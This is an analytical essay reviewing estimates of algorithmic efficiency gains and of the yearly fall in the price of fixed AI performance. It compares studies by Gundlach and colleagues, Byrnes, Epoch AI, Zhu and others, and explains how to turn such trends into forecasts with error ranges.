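All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

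Most of the changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so anyone who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate the total.

That left most of the supposed 22,000-fold saving unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest at larger scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of up to about 29 million parameters and measured how the loss fell with computation. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remainder was proportional to computation to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match the Transformer's loss, an LSTM's computation has to grow as the Transformer's to the power 0.093/0.067,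 or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

A second gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when developers learned to divide computation better between parameters and data. They had been following a rule from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which gave large models too many parameters and too little training text. The newer rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, increases parameters and data in equal proportion.

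At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated savings are 352-fold from the move to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the better division of computation and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues spread this over 2012–2023, which gives 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure would be about 2.5-fold a year over the same period, so the yearly rates differ much less than the totals do. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, all the progress of the period might amount to about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

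The measured rate therefore depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose each model in a series of modern Transformers uses more computation than the last, but all share the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the series gets 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

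There is reason to discount the historical rate when forecasting the price of a fixed level of performance. A developer aiming for that level saves computation only once by switching to the Transformer, and nearly all developers have already switched. The part of the past trend that came from increasingly large training runs offers no further saving at that level.

The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, at least 10,000 times below the scale in the headline result. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, which includes the original 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has criticised the extrapolation but broadly accepted the point about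 scale.

### What the figures count

Steven Byrnes takes the argument further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay in which he says he is no expert on training language models. He thinks the apparent agreement between three figures is a coincidence, because they measure different things. The figures are the eight-month halving time, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold yearly saving on inference in *The Price of Progress*.

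Byrnes attributes much of the eight-month figure to one-time changes. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. An estimate that ignores scale would show a tenfold improvement over those seven years, about 39% a year, even if Transformers had not changed. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of 2022, improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or at most about 1.3-fold a year.

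Amodei's figure would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and Byrnes suspects that it includes some double counting. For example, a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed might buy more chips and drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but the company is only as efficient as it was before. A forecaster who adds that gain to the growth in hardware counts it twice. The same double counting happens when engineers make a model work in a new chip's 4-bit format and the chip's higher peak speed is already in the hardware trend.

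Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including text written by paid experts and the outputs of stronger models. He tests his account on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed sixfold, the learning algorithm fivefold, adjustments to the hardware and training setup 2.5-fold, and data eightfold. This split is his guess, but the total doesn't depend on it. Excluding his sixfold estimate for hardware, the saving is about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, for a small model.

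Readers challenged several of these steps. One noted that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and listed 15 others used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The reader estimated that one of these, an optimiser called Muon, roughly halves the computation needed by itself. Byrnes raised his guess for how much the learning algorithm had improved from three- to fivefold to tenfold. One of the paper's researchers replied that they had deliberately left out improvements made after mid-2023, because the estimate they were trying to explain ended there.

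The same reader offered a case in which methods seemed to matter more than data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the computation that two publicly documented model families from 2023 needed. Byrnes answered that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books. He also noted that the older model was more efficient, which makes the case odd evidence for progress over time.

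Another reader argued that better training after the initial run should count as a gain in efficiency, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. The reader would also count synthetic data, since better algorithms produce it. The dispute is partly about words, and the label hardly matters for measuring past costs. It matters more for a forecast, because savings from different sources may not last equally long.

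Byrnes proposes that distillation explains most of the yearly fall in inference costs. A reader replied that distillation should make small models better only once, after which they should improve no faster than the large models they learn from. Byrnes answered that if one developer distils an older model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a much better model into 40 billion, the two small models may perform equally well, and the second is cheaper to run. The reader largely accepted this.

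If Byrnes is right, catch-up depends on somebody continuing to build better large models. A rate such as 16-fold a year may then hold for the next year or two but not for a decade in which training budgets grow more slowly. Ten years at that rate would cut the computation needed about a trillionfold, which no one in this debate predicts.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Yearly saving | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
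|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images | Language models and higher levels of accuracy |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), models of 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | Loss on standard texts | Training after the initial run, and gains that depend on scale |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), capability equation | 6-fold (1 to 50) | A capability score from 38 benchmarks | Distilled models and changes in the slope *k* |
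| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison | About 10-fold (2 to 400) | A narrow band of that score | Models without estimates of training computation |
| MIRI, models of 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (mean) | A threshold on the Intelligence Index | Computation used after the initial run and when answering |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold at the scale of leading models | Loss, measured against an LSTM | Better data, tokenisers and methods from after mid-2023 |
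| Byrnes, since 2018 | At most about 1.3-fold | Performance with the same data and setup | The Transformer, the 2022 correction, data, distillation and methods for handling long texts |

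## Measuring the price of a fixed level of performance

A developer who needs less computation can pass the saving on to customers or keep it as profit, so forecasting prices also requires measuring them directly. Researchers have tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score, regressed the cost of running a benchmark on score and date, and built a hedonic index from price lists across the whole market. Their estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold per year.

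### The cheapest model above a threshold

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI took a well-known model's score on a benchmark as a threshold. They listed each later model that reached the threshold at a lower price per token than any before it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the prices. They repeated this for several thresholds on each of six benchmarks. The table shows their series for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond.

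| Date | Cheapest model so far | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

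The simplest way to get a yearly rate from such a series is to compare two of its prices:

> yearly factor = (first price ÷ last price)^(1 ÷ years between them)

The price fell 288-fold in the 1.16 years from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a rate of 133-fold a year. Extending the series to Phi 4 adds seven months in which the price fell by one cent, which lowers the rate to 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a steeper rate, 40-fold a year, because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

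A single release can change the estimated rate even more. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku a week after Mistral Large, and the lowest price fell twelvefold. The price falls about 7-fold a year if GPT-4 is compared with Mistral Large, and 84-fold if GPT-4 is compared with Claude 3 Haiku. Six prices this scattered can't give a precise rate. A standard 95% interval for the slope of the line runs from about 2-fold to 800-fold a year.

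The threshold is also very low. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4's score of 33% is only eight points higher. Phi 4 beat that score by 20 points, so its price is only an upper bound on the price of 33%. A smaller model that nobody tested might have reached 33% for less.

The 900-fold annual rate at the top of Epoch AI's range matches the prices for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, a series of four models over seven months. The last is the same 12-cent Phi 4, and without it the rate would be about 29-fold a year. The ninefold rate at the bottom of the range matches the prices for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, which fell from $2.00 to $0.07 over 19 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not persist.

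Costs on coding benchmarks fall at a rate within this range. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* compares scores with costs on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and on Aider Polyglot. Halving every two months means costs fall 64-fold each year. The cost of matching GPT-4's result on WeirdML, for example, fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents.

Early price falls look steep in all threshold series because of how the series start. The cost of reaching a score is finite only for a model that can reach it (METR, 2026), so a series can't start until some model does, and that model is often a new and expensive flagship.

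### Regressing the cost of a benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the tokens each model used, and fitted all score levels together:

> ln(cost of the run) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *b*₂ × years

The coefficient *b*₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date. The coefficient *b*₂ measures how the cost of a given score changes each year, so that cost falls by a factor of e^(−*b*₂) per year. The transformed score stretches out differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

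Suppose a model scoring 60% costs $10 to run on a benchmark, and a year later a model scoring 80% also costs $10. The transformed score has risen by 0.98. If *b*₁ is 1.5, that gain corresponds to 1.47 log points of price, or a factor of 4.4. The regression therefore implies that a score of 60% would now cost about $2.30, even if nobody sells a model that scores exactly 60%. A lower *b*₁ would imply a smaller price fall from the same two models.

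Gundlach and colleagues took each model's price at its cheapest provider from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices covering 93 models. They dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, is much less certain because it covers only 19 models.

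Including every model made the price declines smaller by almost a factor of two. Many developers aim for speed, or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, so their models can be poor value on GPQA Diamond without being poor products. The rate for good-value models applies to a buyer who keeps switching to the best deal for that one test.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the growing number of tokens that newer models use, especially reasoning models. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also fit nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, so one cheap release has less influence on the result.

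Gundlach and colleagues then split GPQA Diamond into score bands and tracked the cheapest models in each. Cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. The fall at the bottom was slow partly because most of the drop at that level came before their data begin, in April 2024. In Epoch AI's series, the token price of matching GPT-4's score had already fallen to 13 cents by May 2024, and it hardly moved for the rest of the year.

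The same data show that some of the progress in scores came from spending more. At a fixed cost per run, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did overall. Holding cost fixed made much less difference for SWE-bench Verified and AIME, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those scores without directly raising the cost of use.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

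Gundlach and colleagues use the open-weight trend and a published hardware trend to split the fall in price into competition, hardware and algorithms. They measure competition by dividing the yearly fall for closed-weight models by the fall for open-weight ones. The same approach works with the trend for all models in place of the closed-weight trend. For GPQA Diamond, the total fall of 5.3-fold a year is 1.67 log points, which then divides as follows:

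> 1.67 (total) = 0.14 (competition) + 0.36 (hardware) + 1.17 (algorithms)

Algorithms therefore account for about 70% of the fall, or roughly a threefold drop in price each year. That figure is a remainder, so it includes anything that made open-weight models cheaper to run and doesn't appear in the hardware trend. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The remainder also includes any errors in the other two terms.

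The hardware term is the easiest to get wrong. It is based on the purchase price of chips, but many providers rent theirs, and rents rose sharply in 2026. Dividing a price fall from 2026 by the usual hardware factor of 1.43 would attribute part of the fall to a hardware saving that those providers never received, and understate the contribution of algorithms.

Competition may also have a larger effect than 0.14 log points. Among models scoring 40–60%, Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop that open-weight models didn't share, and they suspect competition caused it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also interprets falling token prices as a sign of both a more competitive market and large efficiency gains.

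Gundlach and colleagues support their figure by citing experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), who found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. The wording suggests that this is the total gain over two years, which would be about 1.8-fold a year. The experiments would then support a substantial contribution from algorithms, but not one as large as threefold a year.

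### A hedonic index for the whole market

Zhu set out to measure prices as a statistical agency might, across every model on sale and not only the best bargains. The data cover 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. To compare quality, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale, then fitted this equation to the models that had both a price and a capability estimate:

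> ln(price per token) = *a* + *b* × capability + month effect

The month effects trace the price of a given capability over time. The value of *b*, the premium for a more capable model, has itself changed, so Zhu refits the equation in overlapping 13-month windows and chains the latest movement from each. A change in the index has two parts:

> change in index = change in average log price − *b* × change in average capability

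From January 2025 to July 2026, the average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year. New models also raised average capability, and that gain was worth 0.58 log points a year at the estimated premium for capability. The capability-adjusted price index therefore fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), entirely because of the capability gain.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index fell by 0.81 log points in 2025, then rose by 0.05 from January to July 2026. The interval for that rise runs from −0.19 to +0.28, so there is no clear evidence of a fall in those months. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, lowers the yearly rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43 log points.

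The capability scale is a larger source of uncertainty. Models may have trained on the questions in older benchmarks, which would raise their scores without making them more capable. Zhu could test nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if questions had leaked. Refitting the scale without those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but the rate fell from 0.89 to 0.38 log points a year in the version that treats each capability estimate as exact.

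This can happen because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Removing the six benchmarks left the rise in average capability about the same but roughly halved the estimated premium for capability, which the index uses to value every improvement. Zhu's central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89 across three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, each with and without the six benchmarks, and two of the six intervals include zero.

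Zhu's November 2026 version replaces an earlier one that reported a fall of 0.73 log points a year. The earlier calculation included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but most of the apparent drop came from the change of source. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

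### Why the cost per question fell faster

In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured a much faster fall. Roodman and Bye also present the study's results. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards: GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests, chess puzzles and puzzles based on unfamiliar games. For each score, they found the lowest cost per question at which any model reached it, counting the tokens used. On average, that cost fell 13-fold a year.

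Costs fell faster on mathematics (50–52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year) than on the games (39–43% a quarter, or 7- to 9-fold a year). Costs also fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score. Emberson and Roodman suggest this is because the first seller can charge a premium until rivals catch up, but they did not test this explanation.

Their comparison of o3 with GPT-5.6 Luna on GPQA Diamond starts at that early stage. The 75% score is adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and it corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. The cost of reaching it fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold, so it should not be treated as a typical rate.

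Zhu's index fell only 1.67-fold a year, partly because it includes offers that a careful buyer would ignore. Suppose a model costs $10 in January, and by July an equally capable rival costs $1 while the old model still costs $10. The fixed-performance price has fallen tenfold. An index that weights each listing equally takes the geometric mean of the two July prices, $3.16, and so shows about a threefold fall.

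Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, which is much closer to Emberson and Roodman's method. The lowest token price fell 1.6-fold a year with the threshold at the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year with it at the 75th percentile.

These figures still differ from the 13-fold figure in what they cover. Emberson and Roodman include 2023 and 2024, when some token prices fell very quickly, while Zhu's calculation starts in 2025. Emberson and Roodman's thresholds also include scores that models had only just reached, where costs fall fastest. Finally, they count savings from using fewer tokens, which a token price index does not measure.

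Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. One version of the index fell by 0.48 log points a year and two others rose, by 0.31 and 0.79, but every uncertainty interval included zero. These results are weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's token counts all date from mid-2026 and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu concludes that the estimate cannot be tested with these data.

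A smaller check by Zhu suggests that the measured price decline depends heavily on the choice of models. For 56 models with usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the hedonic index fell by 1.94 log points a year, or 7-fold. Giving more weight to models that customers used more increased the decline to 3.07 log points a year, or 22-fold. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests the main index understates how quickly prices fell for customers who moved to better offers.

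Emberson and Roodman's method has the opposite bias as a measure of what people pay, since customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears. This also complicates their comparison with other technologies, such as DNA sequencing, whose price fell 1.84-fold a year from 2001 to 2025. Pplware notes that the "price of thought" covers a changing range of services, while the market prices they compare it with are for products that were probably more uniform. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that their AI price curve is extrapolated before 2023, so its fall of several hundred thousandfold over five years is only partly measured.

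Training on benchmark questions could also exaggerate the price fall. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this risk, which they call "benchmark-maxxing", but describes it as unlikely to explain the entire result. In Zhu's test of the older benchmarks, removing the suspect ones more than halved one estimate of the price fall, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

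### List prices and true costs

All these studies rely on posted prices, which can differ from what customers pay. Sellers offer discounts for text they have already processed, for work that can wait, and for large commitments, and they rarely publish the terms they give big companies. Suppose a posted price falls from $10 to $8 while the typical discount grows from 10% to 50%. The posted price falls 1.25-fold, but the price customers pay falls from $9 to $4, or 2.25-fold. Zhu notes that the public record doesn't show whether discounts have grown or shrunk. Posted prices can also be ambiguous. One model in Zhu's data had three at its release, depending on where the customer bought it.

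The gap between price and production cost matters more for a long forecast. Suppose serving a task costs a seller 10 cents and the seller charges 40 cents. Two years later, serving the task costs about 3.3 cents, but the seller charges 2.7 cents because investors are covering its losses. The price has fallen 15-fold while the cost has fallen threefold. The remaining fivefold drop came from the ratio of price to cost, which fell from 4 to 0.8. Projecting the 15-fold fall forward would assume that the seller can keep making larger losses relative to its costs. If the seller had to break even, the price would rise by a quarter.

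Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the measured fall in prices came from shrinking markups. The open-weight comparison is the best available evidence, but the providers of those models may also sell below cost to win customers. A price decline that continued for years among open-weight models with many independent providers would be better evidence of lower costs than a sudden cut by one large company.

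Such cuts can be large. In the summer of 2026, Latent Space, an AI newsletter, compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna when the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, about one-thirteenth as much, about four months after GPT-5.4 set that score. The newsletter calculated that this is equivalent to a fall of about 2,000-fold a year, and advised readers to discount the figure because developers train for public benchmarks. Another reason to discount it is that OpenAI chose both prices, so the comparison may reflect a change in strategy as much as a change in cost. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within the same six weeks, which suggests that they were responding to each other.

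### The price of a score and the price of a correct answer

In *Razavi-Bench*, Zhang, Toomey and Jang (2026) test whether work also gets cheaper when reaching a given score does. They gave 73 models the same 50 questions about analog circuits three times each, and another model graded the answers. The table shows the cost of all 150 answers from the cheapest suitable model. The last column converts each fall in cost to a yearly rate, counting from the month a model first reached the score to November 2026.

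| Score | Cost when first reached | Cost in November 2026 | Fall | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.22 | 11-fold | 14-fold |
| 70% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.93 | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 80% | $19.27 (February 2026) | $2.73 | 7.1-fold | 14-fold |
| 90% | $79.33 (June 2026) | $4.77 | 17-fold | about 850-fold |

The 60% and 70% thresholds both start with Gemini 3 Flash at the same cost. Their rates differ fivefold only because the cheapest model above 60% in November scored below 70%. The 90% rate is extreme because it covers five months and starts with Claude Fable 5, one of the most expensive models in the test. It is about as high as the top of Epoch AI's range, for much the same reasons.

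These costs use November 2026 list prices for every model, so the table leaves out any price cuts made to older models after their release and may understate the falls in cost. Leaked answers could make the falls look larger than they were. Razavi's full reference answers became public on 30 June 2026, and all the models that set the November costs came out after that. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly 90% of the improvement in the top score came before that date. But that figure covers only the best models, so it doesn't show whether the leak helped the cheap models that later matched them.

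The cost of a correct answer changed much less. Zhang and colleagues compared answers to questions that models had answered with full marks both before 2026 and since July 2026. The median fully correct answer cost 5.2 cents from the older models and 3.9 cents from the recent ones, a fall of a quarter. Within each question, however, the cost of such an answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The overall median could still fall because it also depends on which models and questions the correct answers come from, and more of them now come from cheap models.

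The cost of reaching a score is based on the cheapest model that does well enough across the whole test, while the median cost of a correct answer is calculated across every model that got the question right, however expensive. A customer who looks for the cheapest adequate model gets the large savings in the table, but one who keeps switching to new models that write longer answers may pay more for the same result. Spending on long agent tasks raises a similar problem on a larger scale.

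### Reconciling the rates

For a customer who regularly switches to the cheapest adequate model, the best evidence suggests that the cost of a fixed score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues count tokens, as do Emberson and Roodman, and the two studies reach overlapping rates with different methods. The cost should fall faster for a level that a model has only just reached and more slowly for one reached several years ago. Customers who stay with one model shouldn't expect their costs to fall nearly as fast. The table gives the period, unit and threshold behind each estimate.

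| Estimate | Period | Unit | Threshold or measure of quality | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | March 2023 – October 2024 | Price per token | GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU | 9-fold |
| Epoch AI | March 2023 – December 2024 | Price per token | GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond (33%) | 40-fold |
| Epoch AI | May – December 2024 | Price per token | GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond (53%) | 900-fold |
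| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark | All scores, good-value models only | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark | Bottom and top score bands on GPQA Diamond | 1.7-fold and 31-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 – 2026 | Cost per question | All scores on five benchmarks, cheapest model | 13-fold (75-fold at first, 4.7-fold after two years) |
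| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 – July 2026 | Price per token | Capability scale, all models on sale | 1.67-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, cheapest model | January 2025 – July 2026 | Price per token | Above the median or 75th percentile of January 2025 | 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold |
| Zhu, completed tasks | Various, April 2025 – July 2026 | Price per task | Capability scale, token counts from mid-2026 | No fall established |
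| Zhang and colleagues, cost of a score | December 2025 – November 2026 | Cost of 150 answers | 60% to 90% on Razavi-Bench | 2.8-fold to about 850-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, correct answers | Before 2026, compared with since July 2026 | Median cost per answer | Full marks on the same questions | 1.3-fold in total |

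## Turning a fitted trend into a forecast with an error range

A forecaster who starts from one of these yearly rates has to choose a rule for extending it and estimate how far off the forecast could be. The history of AI prices is too short to test either step well, but researchers have tested both on dozens of older technologies.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant factor each year. Wright's law ties cost to experience instead. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. If *y* is the log of the cost and *x* is the log of everything produced so far, the two laws are:

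> Moore's law: *y* = *y*₀ + *μ* × years
>
> Wright's law: *y* = *y*₀ + *ω* × *x*

Both *μ* and *ω* are negative when costs fall. For example, if costs fall 20% with every doubling of production, *ω* is about −0.32.

Applying Moore's law to AI requires only dated prices for a fixed level of performance. Wright's law also requires a count of past production and a forecast of how fast that count will grow, and it isn't obvious what to count. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares training tokens to the aircraft Wright studied, but extra training tokens improve a particular model and don't directly determine what customers pay. The number of tokens sellers have generated for customers would fit better, but there is no complete public record of it.

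Missing early records are less of a problem. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fill such gaps by assuming that production had always grown at its observed rate. On that assumption, if AI use grows fourfold a year, all use before the first recorded year adds up to only a third of that year's use, compared with 20 times the first recorded year's output for a product growing 5% a year.

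*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data up to a past date and checking them against later data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws fit past costs well but forecast badly, which suggests it had too many parameters for such short records.

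Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law across 51 technologies, even though they tested it with the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If the log of cumulative production rises by *r* each year, Wright's law predicts that the log of the cost will change by *ω* × *r* each year, which is a constant yearly change, as in Moore's law. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated *ω* at −0.380 and *r* at 0.318, which gives a yearly change of −0.121, the same as the trend they measured directly.

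Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. Suppose the price of achieving a given score falls fivefold a year while cumulative use grows fourfold, so that *ω* is −1.16. If cumulative use later grows only twofold a year, Wright's law predicts that the price will fall 2.2-fold a year, while Moore's law still predicts fivefold. Wright's law is therefore useful for estimating how prices would change if AI companies expanded more slowly. But its forecast is right only if greater use causes prices to fall, and some of the causation surely runs the other way, since people use more of something when it gets cheaper.

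### Why forecast errors grow

The usual way to apply Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logs of past prices and extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treat the log price as a random walk with drift:

> *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Each year the log price moves by the drift, *μ*, plus a random shock, *n*, with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. If one halves the price, all later prices are half what they would otherwise have been. The forecast therefore starts from the latest price, whereas a fitted line can start well above or below it. Nagy and colleagues extended a fitted line when the price of solar electricity was above trend, so their forecast fell sharply in the first year. Someone forecasting from the chip rents of 2026 also has to decide whether to assume that high prices will persist.

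Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The prices in the middle cancel out, which leaves:

> estimated *μ* = (last log price − first log price) ÷ *m*

To forecast *τ* years ahead, they add *τ* times the estimated drift to the latest log price. The actual log price will move by *τ* times the true drift, plus *τ* new shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives:

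> error = *τ* × (true *μ* − estimated *μ*) + sum of the *τ* future shocks

The variances of independent shocks add, so the future shocks contribute *τK*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes and has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Multiplying it by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is:

> variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

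The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from the estimated drift. This is a serious problem for forecasting AI prices, because many of the price series cover less than four years and people want forecasts ten years ahead.

This error can be large in practice. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. Compounded over three years, that interval runs from a 15-fold fall to a fall of about 1,500-fold, before allowing for any future shocks. For SWE-bench Verified, the one-year interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

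### Corrections and a test on 53 technologies

The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and a few unusually calm years can make the estimate too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives more probability to extreme outcomes when *m* is small.

They also allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's price change to resemble the last. In this version, a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carries over into the next year. The variance of the error becomes:

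> *K*² × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] ÷ (1 + *θ*²)

A positive *θ* makes runs of good or bad years more likely. These runs distort the estimated drift and push future prices further from the trend. For long series and distant forecasts, Lafond and colleagues give a simpler approximation that multiplies the original variance by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). With *θ* at 0.63, this nearly doubles the variance.

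To test the method, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the version without autocorrelation predicted errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting *θ* to 0.63 matched the real errors well, whereas the average of the values estimated from individual technologies was only 0.25.

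Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. The test probably makes the method look a little better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies to exclude, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster working at the time wouldn't have known which technologies would stop improving.

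### A worked example

Suppose the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen fivefold a year, or 1.61 log points, over four yearly changes, and that *K* is 0.8 log points. This value of *K* is plausible. Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall faster also fluctuate more, and extending their two fitted relationships to a fivefold yearly fall gives a *K* of 0.7 or 1.2. This extrapolates far beyond their data, in which the fastest decline was 2.3-fold a year, for DNA sequencing.

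After three years, the central forecast is a fall of 5³, or 125-fold. The variance is 0.64 × (3 + 9/4) = 3.36, of which 1.92 comes from future shocks and 1.44 from the estimated drift. The standard deviation is therefore 1.83 log points. An 80% range under the normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, which is 2.35 log points or a factor of about 10.5. This gives a forecast range of a 12-fold to 1,300-fold fall.

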